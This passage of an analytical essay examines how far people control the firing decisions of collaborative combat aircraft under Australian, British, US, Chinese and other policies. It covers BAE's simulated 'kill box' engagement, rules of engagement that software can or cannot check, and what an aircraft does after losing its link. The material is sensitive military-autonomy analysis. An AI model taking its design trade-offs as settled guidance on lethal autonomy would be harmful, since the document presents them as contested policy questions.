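The Australian Human Rights Commission told the same inquiry that Article 36 reviews lack transparency and accountability, because states need not disclose the results and no mechanism makes them carry out a review. It wanted an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone able to scrutinise the machine's output, and a ban on lethal technology that can't operate with one. Professor Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland thought existing law was a sufficient foundation and argued that the state is responsible even when no individual had criminal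 intent.

The committee agreed that Article 36 was adequate and that state responsibility would fill any gap. This resolves the concern about whether the law covers autonomous weapons but does little to resolve the Commission's complaint that outsiders can't check the reviews, which the committee's concluding comments do not address. Defence could publish a summary of the conditions that reviewers attached to a weapon without releasing its test data, but it has not done so for the Ghost Bat.

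### The AI policy of March 2026

Australia had not yet published its principles for military AI when Sanders wrote in 2024. The Australian Department of Defence published them in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which requires lawful use, controls in proportion to the risk, and adherence to five principles, including reliability and individual accountability.

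The policy partly addresses the worry about diffuse responsibility. At each stage of a system's life, one identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for it, and officials must document each transfer to a new officer. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. These are mostly people who buy and manage equipment, so the Accountable Officer for a Ghost Bat may well be someone other than the person who approves its shots. Whoever approves a shot would still be accountable for that decision.

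The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model", a description of how people and the AI interact. The policy's examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, human-machine teaming and teams of machines, but it doesn't require any of them for weapons. It also has nothing like the senior review in the US directive, so an Australian official could apparently choose a model with less human control without anyone else's approval, although other defence procedures might still require it.

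### What is left for the person who approves the shot

The Cove article describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. It argues that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for what the commander must check in that time. The example involves a targeting cell working through a list, but an E-7A operator could face the same problem with less time.

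As a remedy, it suggests that an operator read out the recommendation, the software's confidence in it, the model and the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike. A legal officer would ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. In an E-7A, that could mean checking the target against the aircraft's own radar and the planned routes of friendly aircraft. Even a shortened version of this procedure might take too long in an air battle, but it would give the operator specific steps to follow besides agreeing with the software.

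The gap is more pressing when Australia works with allies. The commander in the Cove article has to ask whether the strike follows the partner's standard or Australia's. A Ghost Bat has already flown with a US unit, and Australian and American researchers helped Boeing develop the software for the E-7A trial. An Australian operator might one day direct an American CCA, or an American operator an Australian one. The Cove article also notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks in September 2025.

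### What Australia has not published

Australia has not published how many Ghost Bats one person may direct, or whether the limit would differ between an E-7A and a fighter. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, has spoken of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, but that is the mix the government wants in its fleet, not a limit on how many one person may direct. For example, if E-7A operators directed most of the drones, many fighter pilots would supervise none.

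Australia has also not said who may authorise a Ghost Bat to fire in combat, whether each shot would need its own approval, or how long an approval would last. Hogan's statement that a person is always in control is less specific than the US Air Force's promise on weapon release. Both Ghost Bat weapon tests used separate approval for each shot, but Australia could start approving engagements in advance without contradicting its 2026 AI policy.

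## What do the European and Asian programs specify?

British policy states that a person can control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, without watching the attack. American and Australian officials have not said this explicitly. BAE Systems, which built the first British-designed CCA, has described a simulated attack of this kind, in which the aircraft had more freedom than in the US and Australian missile tests.

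Programs elsewhere in Europe and Asia range from concepts to aircraft that have fired missiles. For many, the best evidence is a display, a video or a single test, which shows more about the aircraft than about who would decide to fire.

| Program | Milestone | Planned controller | Stated ratio and rule on firing | Best evidence on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Storm Fighter | Brontanax prototype built, first flight due in 2027 | Typhoon pilot or mission commander on the ground | "Five at a time"; firing rule for the program not published | Simulated attack by four CCAs with two Typhoons |
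| Germany, Airbus | Eurofighter due to command drones by 2029 | Eurofighter pilot or command station | Ratio unclear; aircraft acts within the autonomy granted to it | Company descriptions |
| Germany, Helsing CA-1 Europa | Unveiled in September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Helsing's software flew a crewed Gripen E in 2025 |
| France, Germany and Spain, FCAS | In dispute in late 2025 | Crew of a new fighter | Unclear | Program concepts |
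| Turkey, Kizilelma | First flight in December 2022 | Operators on the ground | Unclear | Shot down a target in late 2025 |
| South Korea, LOWUS | Prototype shown in February 2025 | KF-21 fighter crew | Unclear | Program concepts |
| Japan, aircraft to accompany its next fighter | Concepts shown in 2024 | Fighter crew | Unclear | Program concepts |
| India, CATS Warrior | Engine run on the ground in January 2025 | Crew of a two-seat Tejas fighter | Unclear | Program concepts |
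| China, GJ-11 | Shown flying with a J-20 fighter in November 2025 | Probably a fighter crew, by outside inference | Unclear | Official video |
| Russia, S-70 | First flight in 2019 | Su-57 pilot or operators on the ground | Unclear | Flight with an Su-57 in 2019, loss over Ukraine in 2024 |

### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on how the system operates. A pilot could therefore meet the requirement by approving each shot, or by approving an engagement in advance without monitoring it afterward.

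The ministry's main example is a ship under attack, where the ship's defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. Requiring real-time human supervision could get the crew killed. This example favours autonomy because very little else flies at a ship that fast, whereas a CCA hunting for fighters is more likely to meet something that resembles its target. US policy treats the two cases differently, exempting many last-moment defences from senior review but not attacks on a type of target. The British phrase covers both, and officials decide case by case what is appropriate.

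The ministry's default is to team people with machines. It does not treat autonomy as a goal in itself, and it rejects the idea that a more autonomous system is necessarily more capable. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the policy's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, but complained that it lacked detail. That complaint is fair, because the phrase rules out very little until someone decides what a given context requires.

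### The rules in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, supplied some of the missing detail two years later. Its stated aim is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement appropriate to the context. It covers the software in a CCA, since its examples include target recognition, "mission tactics engines" and the allocation of tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces.

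For every agreed context of use, the team responsible must state where people exercise control and who is accountable. If the context changes, the team must review both. For example, a Storm Fighter team might state that a Typhoon pilot controls an attack by choosing an area of open sea in wartime. If the same aircraft were to be used near a busy air route, the team would have to review whether choosing an area is enough.

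Teams must also assess each mode of operation separately and limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by learned software, so it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the military must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

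Who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk rating. Uses with the highest rating go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The armed service concerned can normally approve uses with the lowest rating. AI in "kinetic effects", which would include firing a missile, gets special attention.

The American senior review depends mainly on who selects the target, while the British rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm would be. US policy treats a CCA that attacks only targets its pilot has selected as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, even if its software often mislabels the contacts it shows the pilot, but that flaw should raise the aircraft's British rating.

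British officials rate the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness because a team that is too confident in its safeguards will underestimate the risk, and may also avoid the senior officials best placed to challenge its estimate. The US test is less prone to this error because the difference between a type of target and a specific target doesn't depend on how good the software is.

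JSP 936 also constrains teams less than its many requirements suggest. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, which predates JSP 936, goes further. It says that for "high-risk operations" the RAF may have to modify or dispense with some of its normal acquisition regulation to meet a threat quickly. The strategy does not mention dropping human control, but the testing that human control depends on could be among the first things cut.

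### What the RAF wants from its aircraft

The RAF uses "autonomous collaborative platform" as a broad term for uncrewed aircraft that work with other forces, and calls "loyal wingman" an outdated term. It divides these aircraft into three tiers: disposable, attritable and survivable. The RAF wants the attritable tier, which is closest to a CCA, to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030.

The strategy calls for the aircraft to carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and to recognise targets automatically with their own sensors. Each remote operator is expected to command more aircraft as autonomy improves.

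The RAF's definitions of autonomy are more useful here than the ten-level scale. Under "conditional autonomy", a human operator selects the actions the system carries out. A "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions in conditions an operator has specified, and a "fully autonomous" one does so in all conditions, without supervision. Shot-by-shot approval fits "conditional autonomy", while a pre-approved engagement fits "highly autonomous". The RAF does not specify a level for weapon release.

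StormShroud, the first aircraft in the family, avoids the hardest part of that choice because a mistake with its jammer would be less likely to kill someone directly. The small drone jams enemy radars to protect Typhoons and F-35s, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister hails game-changing UK-made RAF drones*. For the next group, the ministry has asked industry for autonomy that reduces hands-on control but keeps complex missions under human supervision, according to Defense-Aerospace's *RAF Expands Loyal Wingman Program with New UK ACP Tranche 2 Requirements*. That wording would also allow either kind of approval.

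Storm Fighter, the RAF's CCA program, is much newer. *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program* (Newdick, 2026) reported its launch on 16 July 2026, with about £300 million of funding and no formal requirements yet. An earlier British attempt, Project Mosquito, ended in 2022 before its prototype flew.

BAE paid for the Brontanax prototype itself and unveiled it six days after the launch. A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground could direct it, but BAE did not disclose how much it can do without human control, according to TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK's Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). The RAF plans to fly it in 2027. The prototype will inform Storm Fighter, but the RAF may buy that aircraft from another company, so Brontanax is weak evidence of what the service will require. *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) puts an operational Storm Fighter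 in the early 2030s, slightly later than the government's end-of-decade target.

### Five at a time, 500 miles ahead

Britain's official ratio comes from a speech at the Farnborough air show, *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*. Streeting said the aircraft would fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them" and cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon.

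This could mean five aircraft for each pilot, or five shared among several. In the BAE simulation presented at the same show, two Typhoons worked with four CCAs, or two for each crewed fighter. Streeting was on his second day as defence secretary, and his figures are better read as an ambition than a specification.

The distance matters as much as the number. A Typhoon and a CCA flying 500 miles apart at the same height would both have to be above roughly 31,000 feet to have a direct radio link, because the curve of the Earth would block the signal at lower heights. A CCA that flew lower to avoid radar would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay its pilot's orders. The simulated CCAs were much closer to their pilots, perhaps 60 or 70 miles ahead, and a pilot might reasonably expect to approve each shot at that distance. At 500 miles, the RAF would have more reason to rely on limits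 the pilot had set in advance.

### A kill box off Scotland

BAE's simulation is the most informative British evidence about weapon release. *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles Eyed* (Newdick, 2026) reports an account of it by Andrew Mallery-Blythe, a former RAF pilot who works on Typhoon requirements at BAE. In the simulation, set off the east coast of Scotland, the Typhoons stayed about 114 miles from the enemy, which the exercise treated as beyond the range of their Meteor missiles. The CCAs flew at less than half that distance.

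Before the hostile aircraft arrived, someone marked out an area of sky as a "kill box" on the Typhoon's cockpit display. Pressing a button on the screen then authorised the CCAs to "engage anything that enters that kill box", and they began to fire.

This is a very broad pre-approved engagement. Mallery-Blythe mentioned an area but no target type or time limit. One button press also covered several aircraft and apparently several missiles, whereas the US and Australian tests that reached a launch involved one weapon and one target.

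The pilot could see the enemy approaching and presumably drew the box with those aircraft in mind. If so, a person had judged them hostile, and the box mainly determined when and where the CCAs would fire. But the order did not limit the CCAs to those aircraft, so a friendly fighter crossing the box would also count as "anything". The software may have had a separate check for friendly and civilian aircraft, and any sensible operational version would need one, but Mallery-Blythe's account does not include it.

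BAE chose this method partly to reduce the pilot's workload. Mallery-Blythe said closely controlling each CCA would be far too much for one person, and most RAF Typhoons have a single seat. The company has been looking for simple commands a pilot can give with the existing controls on the throttle and stick. Some other countries plan to put a drone controller in the back seat of a two-seat fighter, who could pay more attention to individual targets.

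BAE promises "meaningful human command and control retained throughout" on its *Collaborative combat aircraft* page. The kill box fits that promise only if drawing a box and pressing a button counts as control over everything that follows. British policy could allow that interpretation, but the simulation was a manufacturer's concept, and the RAF has not announced that it would let its pilots give such an order.

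British tests of the links between crewed and uncrewed aircraft have not gone much further. Janes reported that BAE and QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, connected a Typhoon to several drones over military data links, but only in a simulated environment. Real flights were planned to follow.

### Germany's competing offers

Airbus' *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a division of labour much like the American program's, in which a person tasks the aircraft but doesn't fly it. Airbus adds that the aircraft always acts within the level of autonomy granted to it, but this statement doesn't specify how much autonomy the customer will grant for firing.

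Airbus wants the Eurofighter to be able to command uncrewed aircraft by 2029. The same software system, MARS, would run on the fighter and on the CCA, where an AI component called MindShare would replace the pilot, according to Janes. To fly sooner, Airbus is working with Kratos, an American company, to put MARS on its XQ-58 Valkyrie. A European air force could then set the rules for firing in European software, even on a US-designed airframe. It would still need to check whether the aircraft's own weapon-release system enforced those rules.

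Helsing, a German defence AI company, is offering its own aircraft, the CA-1 Europa. The German arms maker Rheinmetall has joined Boeing in offering a third option, the MQ-28. The MQ-28 has already fired a missile at a real target, so there is more evidence about weapon release for it than for the other two. However, that evidence comes from Australian procedures, which Germany would not have to copy.

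The best evidence on Helsing's approach comes from the Swedish company Saab, which flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Helsing's Centaur software in control between late May and early June 2025. Saab announced that Centaur had carried out manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and then cued the pilot to fire, so the decision to fire remained with the pilot.

The division of labour is clear, but the pilot had advantages that a CCA's supervisor would lack. The pilot had felt the manoeuvres, had the fighter's full displays and, like the safety pilots in the X-62A, could take over. On a CA-1, the cue would have to reach someone elsewhere over a radio link. Helsing could still have the software recommend and a person fire, but each approval would take longer and the person would probably know less about the situation.

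France, Germany and Spain also planned uncrewed aircraft, called remote carriers, for their joint Future Combat Air System (FCAS). These would accompany a new crewed fighter and take orders from its crew. By late 2025, a dispute between Dassault and Airbus over who would lead work on the fighter had put the program in doubt. The Eurofighter plan would let Germany field uncrewed aircraft without waiting for that fighter. The first German supervisors would then probably use a cockpit designed long before anyone expected its pilot to direct other aircraft.

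### Turkey, South Korea, Japan and India

Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet built by the drone maker Baykar, shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile in late 2025. The target was real rather than simulated, as in Australia. Newdick mentions the shootdown alongside the American tests as an example of CCA-type aircraft firing at long range.

A hit shows that the aircraft, its sensors and the missile can work together, but not whether a person picked the target, approved the launch or only monitored the flight. The Kizilelma's operators work from the ground, like the crews of Turkey's older armed drones, so they may well have approved the shot directly.

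The South Korean and Indian programs both pair an uncrewed jet with a domestically developed fighter. Korean Air showed a prototype of its LOWUS aircraft, which is meant to fly with the KF-21, in February 2025. Hindustan Aeronautics ground-tested the engine of its CATS Warrior a month earlier and plans for a two-seat Tejas to direct the aircraft. Japan is at an earlier stage and intends uncrewed aircraft to accompany the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy.

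### Official statements and inference in China and Russia

The public evidence on China's aircraft consists of official footage, air show displays and outsiders' guesswork. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, in formation with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft. The video is good evidence that China flies them together, but it doesn't establish who controlled the GJ-11, because someone on the ground could have been directing it throughout.

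The FH-97A is further from service. Its state-owned manufacturer displayed it as a loyal wingman at the 2022 Zhuhai air show, but companies display what they hope to sell, and the air force may never buy it.

Outsiders expect Chinese fighter crews to direct uncrewed aircraft mainly because of the two-seat J-20S. A stealth fighter doesn't need a second person to fly it, and Chinese media have shown computer-generated images of a two-seat J-20 with GJ-11 drones. The inference is plausible, but the second crew member might instead spend most of a mission on electronic warfare or on commanding other crewed aircraft. This evidence also doesn't show whether that person would approve each shot.

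Russia's defence ministry announced in 2019 that its S-70, a large flying wing, had flown with an Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators had lost control of it. The shooting is well documented, but the loss of control is inferred from Russia's decision to destroy its own aircraft. If that inference is right, a crewed fighter had to stop the S-70 because its software and radio link did not, and few air forces would want to depend on having a fighter close enough to do that.

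### China's narrow definition

China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that almost no CCA would qualify. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough force to kill. An armed CCA does.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task. A pilot who approves even a broad engagement has arguably intervened.
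- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it. A supervisor can recall a CCA as long as the link works.
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon attacks regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target. A CCA that looks for one model of fighter does not.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. A CCA whose software changes only when engineers update it does not.

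The paper does not explicitly require a weapon to have all five characteristics, but that is the most natural reading, because if one were enough, lethality alone would make every armed aircraft unacceptable. On that reading, an engineer could take a weapon out of the category just by adding a way to switch it off. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the ban would restrict China and other military powers very little.

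BAE's kill box would also fall outside the definition, because a pilot starts the engagement and can presumably cancel it. It comes closer to indiscriminate killing than the other examples do, since the CCAs attack whatever enters the box.

The "acceptable" category is more demanding. China expects these weapons to remain under human control at all times, and people must be able to suspend them at any moment. A CCA that continues an approved attack after losing its link would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because nobody could suspend it. But it would not clearly be unacceptable either, since a person ordered the attack and the software still looks for a particular target. Such an aircraft seems to fall between the two categories, yet it is the kind that air forces have most reason to build for heavily jammed airspace.

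A narrow definition may be easier for rival states to agree on, and a ban on weapons that nobody can stop would have some value. But the definition is little guide to how the Chinese air force would use a GJ-11, because the paper is a diplomatic position and Chinese rules for pilots could be much stricter.

### The same order under different policies

In BAE's simulation, a pilot orders CCAs to attack anything that enters a box. An American program would need senior review before using such an order, because the pilot selects an area and the software selects the targets. Britain could count the order as context-appropriate involvement if officials judged the limits good enough, and the system's risk rating would determine who approved it. Australian policy apparently would not require a senior review like the American one. China's definition at the UN would not classify the weapon as unacceptable.

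NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, but they wouldn't settle the matter either. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from a military research centre that advises NATO, defines these aircraft as "mission-autonomous" systems that team with human crews. The alliance's air forces expect to operate them together, so a British pilot might be allowed to give an order that an American pilot in the same formation could not, at least until the American aircraft had passed its review.

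The programs differ less in practice than in policy. In the American, Australian and Swedish tests with published details, software manoeuvred the aircraft and a person ordered or approved each weapon launch, or would have been the one to fire. The broadest delegation to software took place in a British simulator.

But test procedures aren't binding in war, and Britain has not yet published its requirements for Storm Fighter. The ministry could use them to specify whether a pilot must name a target or a type of target, how large a geographic box may be and when an approval expires. These rules would be easier to settle before a company has designed its cockpit display around a single button.

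## What may the aircraft do under its rules of engagement, and when its link is lost?

A supervisor who controls a CCA's weapons still needs permission to use them under the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Commanders write these rules for a particular operation and can change them overnight, so an aircraft running the same software might have to hold fire one day and be free to attack the next.

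The rules of engagement for CCAs are not public. Final rules may not exist, since no US squadron flies the aircraft operationally yet. Governments also usually keep detailed rules secret because an enemy could exploit them. The general framework is public, and it shows which rules would be hard to delegate to a machine.

### What the rules contain

Under the US Standing Rules of Engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, a unit's commander always has the right and the duty to defend it against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). If a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, crews may attack it without waiting for either, and need only establish that the target belongs to that force.

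This step is positive identification, which US forces have commonly defined as reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. A single clue is usually not enough, so a fighter crew might combine the lack of a friend-or-foe reply, a radar signature, the airfield the contact came from and a report from a controller in another aircraft.

Countries differ on how far self-defence extends, so allies flying together may have different rules. The Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published in 2009, offers model rules that drafters can choose from and adapt.

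Air forces also use three short settings that a commander can pass to every crew at once:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets that meet the criteria for being hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any target that nobody has identified as friendly.

The crew may attack an unknown contact under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Even under weapons free, the law of war requires the crew to do what it feasibly can to check that the target is military.

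### Which rules can software check?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons it covers to comply with the rules of engagement. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence act would also require the systems themselves to operate in compliance with those rules. Testers could hardly verify that unless engineers had put the rules into a form a computer can check, which is much easier for some rules than for others.

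| Rule | What software can check | What it can get wrong, or leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the target is inside a boundary on a map | A false satellite-navigation signal can shift the aircraft's estimate of its own position |
| Time limit | The clock | The reasons for the order may lapse before the time does |
| Altitude | The target's height | Airliners and fighters often fly at the same height |
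| Transponder replies | Whether the contact answers, and with what code | Silence may be a fault, and an enemy can copy a civilian code |
| Target list | Whether the contact resembles a listed type | Both sides may fly the same type |
| Hostile intent | Heading, speed and radar emissions | Whether the behaviour is a threat, a bluff or a mistake |
| Proportionality | Roughly who and what is near the target | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain |
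| Surrender or distress | An emergency code, or lowered landing gear | Whether the crew has really stopped fighting |

The first five rules are comparisons with stored values. Testers can run thousands of cases and count the errors, and a computer will probably apply an altitude limit more consistently than a tired pilot. But the comparison is only as good as its data. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so an order to attack any Su-27 in an area would also cover friendly aircraft unless something else told them apart.

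The last three need interpretation. Judging hostile intent requires inferring what another person plans to do, and the same turn can mean different things in different situations. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Surrender is rare in air combat and has no universally agreed signal. A pilot who lowers the landing gear and rocks the wings may be surrendering, but software that checks only for a listed type of fighter would classify the aircraft as a slow, easy target. The law also forbids attacks on a crew parachuting from an aircraft in distress, which matters if a CCA has permission to keep firing until its target is destroyed.

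Engineers can still write cautious rules to replace some of these judgments, such as "never fire at an aircraft transmitting an emergency code". Such rules are safer when they only forbid attacks, because wrongly allowing a shot can kill an airliner's passengers, whereas wrongly blocking one loses the shot and perhaps the pilot it would have protected. It would therefore be sensible to give software many more grounds for vetoing an attack than for starting one. But an enemy who discovered the emergency-code rule could transmit the code, so a person may need to be able to override even a veto.

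### An unidentified jet near an air route

Suppose a CCA is on patrol during a crisis, before any war, with its supervisor in an F-22 well behind it. Its radar detects a jet eighty kilometres ahead and fifteen kilometres outside a civil air route, flying at 900 kilometres an hour and an altitude of 10,500 metres. The jet does not answer military or civil transponder interrogations, and then it turns directly towards the CCA.

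Software can establish all of this in seconds, but the facts fit several explanations. The jet could be an airliner that has a failed transponder and is avoiding a thunderstorm, a neutral country's fighter coming to investigate, or an enemy fighter beginning an attack.

Under weapons hold, the supervisor may order a shot only in self-defence or with specific permission, and a turn by the jet is weak evidence of hostile intent. Weapons tight also rules out attacking the jet while it is unidentified. Weapons free would appear to permit an attack, because nobody has identified the jet as friendly, although the legal duty to check whether it is an airliner would remain. Software that applied the setting literally would fire. For this reason, a commander would be unwise to choose weapons free beside a civil air route, but the setting may cover a large region and the air route only a small part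 of it.

The supervisor mainly needs more information. Air traffic controllers may know of an airliner that has left its route, and the jet's crew may answer a call on the emergency frequency. If the CCA also flies at 900 kilometres an hour, the two aircraft will meet in two minutes and forty seconds. If the CCA turns around, the jet can close the gap only by speeding up, and a jet that goes supersonic is almost certainly not an airliner. The software could check the jet's speed well. That check would help avoid the worst mistake, shooting down an airliner, but would not show that the jet was hostile.

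If the jet then switched its radar to a mode for guiding missiles, the case for hostile intent would be much stronger but still not conclusive, because fighter crews have done this to intimidate one another in peacetime. Whether to treat it as the start of an attack depends on recent incidents, on what diplomats are saying and on how the other side's pilots usually behave, little of which a CCA's sensors can detect.

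People also misjudge such cases. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's system recorded it climbing. A program that blocked shots at climbing aircraft in a civil air route might have prevented this, but it might also have protected an attacker who had learned to climb along the route. The case supports using software in the checks. It is weaker evidence for letting software infer intent, because the ship's data correctly showed the climb but did not show what the pilot meant to do.

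### May an uncrewed aircraft defend itself?

A pilot under attack may fire to stay alive. Whether a CCA may do so is less clear, because losing one would cost about $30 million but no lives. The standing rules treat an attack on US forces as a hostile act, and a CCA belongs to those forces, so a supervisor could probably order it to shoot back. That doesn't mean software should be allowed to decide. The usual argument for firing without waiting for a person is that somebody will die in the meantime, which does not apply to an aircraft with no one aboard.

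Governments have treated the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This evidence is indirect, because deciding to retaliate later differs from deciding to act in self-defence on the spot, but it suggests that a CCA that killed a fighter pilot to save itself could put its government in a difficult position.

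The case for firing is much stronger when the CCA protects its supervisor. The standing rules let a unit defend other US forces nearby, and Pentagon policy on autonomy has become more permissive about such defence. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they were aboard the crewed vehicle they defended. The 2023 version added "networked" defence, so the weapon may now be elsewhere, such as on a CCA flying beside an F-22, where nobody can shut it down by hand. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explained in *Noteworthy* (2023) that the old policy kept people close enough to such weapons to do so if one malfunctioned.

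The exemption still applies more clearly to an incoming missile than to the crewed fighter that launched it. The Air Force's promise is stricter, and seems to require the F-22 pilot to approve even a shot that protects the F-22.

Uncrewed aircraft could also make a force more restrained. A pilot who may have only seconds to live has good reason to treat another aircraft's ambiguous turn as an attack, and fear and exhaustion make mistakes more likely. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls being with a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, and still argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons. A CCA's supervisor, who may also be tired or in danger, can let an unknown jet come closer, examine it with the CCA's sensors, and accept losing the CCA if the jet is hostile.

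Commanders may disagree, because a squadron with eight CCAs and no replacements for months will want to keep all eight. Each one also carries missiles that may be scarcer than the aircraft, and its loss could leave a gap that lets an enemy reach the F-22. An adversary who learns that CCAs never shoot back will probably harass them. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water.

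The argument for restraint seems strongest in a crisis, when one wrong shot could start a war. Commanders could write that restraint into the rules by, for example, requiring a CCA to have evidence of a missile launch before firing in its own defence, while letting a pilot act on hostile intent. The argument is much weaker in a war against a declared enemy, because crews no longer need to wait for a threat and the main question is whether they have identified the target correctly. Commanders could also be more patient with a fleet of 1,000 CCAs than with the first 150.

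### What happens when the link fails

The supervisor can lose contact with the aircraft if an enemy jams the link, a mountain or the curve of the Earth blocks it, or a radio breaks. When this happens, remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper usually fly a route that their crews programmed in advance. A public account of what CCAs will do is hard to find, but there are four main possibilities.

| Behaviour after losing the link | Advantage | Risk | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
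|---|---|---|---|
| Return | People get the aircraft back and can decide again | An enemy can send CCAs home with a jammer | Raises no question of target selection |
| Loiter | The link may come back | The aircraft burns fuel and becomes easier to find | Raises no question of target selection |
| Continue a pre-approved engagement | The attack survives the jamming | Nobody can cancel it | Semi-autonomous if a person selected the particular targets, otherwise autonomous |
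| Choose new targets | The aircraft can respond to an enemy who moves | No person has judged the targets | Autonomous |

Designers can combine these lost-link responses. A CCA might finish an attack on a fighter that its supervisor had already marked as a target, loiter for five minutes and then return to base. Even the return takes planning, because an armed aircraft that can't answer calls has to cross airspace where friendly crews and air defences are watching for intruders.

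The most important choice is whether the aircraft may still fire after losing its link. In one design, permission to fire lapses unless the supervisor's system renews it, perhaps every ten seconds. Losing the link then disarms the CCA, which protects against mistakes but lets the enemy disarm it with a jammer. In the other, permission lasts until it expires or the supervisor cancels it. The CCA can then attack despite jamming, but the supervisor cannot stop the attack while the link is down.

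Another problem with the second design is that rules of engagement may change while the aircraft is out of contact. If a CCA loses its link at 11:50 with thirty minutes left on its permission to attack, and a ceasefire begins at noon, it could still attack twenty minutes into the ceasefire, even if its order was lawful when given. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but makes the aircraft less useful.

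A supervisor might still be able to stop a CCA over a link too weak to carry video. Video needs a lot of capacity, but an order to cease fire can be a very short message, which engineers can repeat and protect against jamming. Without the video, however, the supervisor would have less information for deciding whether to stop the aircraft.

### The lost-link rule that disappeared

The 2012 directive had a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which would include a CCA that attacks only targets its pilot has selected. Engineers had to design these systems so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. An aircraft that lost its link could therefore finish an attack on a fighter its pilot had already selected, but could not look for a new target.

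The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not contain the 2012 rule, which is no longer US policy. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, but it had not appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be current.

The deletion probably had little practical effect. A CCA that is meant to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode under the 2023 definitions, so it normally needs senior review. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule, so that rule was not an absolute ban. Scharre set out to comment on only the most significant changes in 2023 and did not mention the deletion, which is consistent with a small effect.

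The 2023 directive also requires each engagement to stay within the time and area its commander intended, which Scharre takes to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". A CCA that has lost its link may still hunt for a type of target within an approved area, if the weapon has passed its review. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that engineers must guard against. But it adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so it does not rule out an aircraft that keeps fighting under jamming.

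Human Rights Watch objected to a different deletion. The 2012 text required engineers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version omits that phrase. A Pentagon official said that the word "control" had caused confusion and was removed for technical accuracy. The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who can interfere with a link may try to send false orders as well as block real ones. Other passages partly address it by still requiring protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

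There would still be good reason to restore the lost-link rule, because it gave testers a simple check. They could cut the link, show the aircraft a target that nobody had selected, and see whether it fired. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is harder to test because it depends on what the designers intend.

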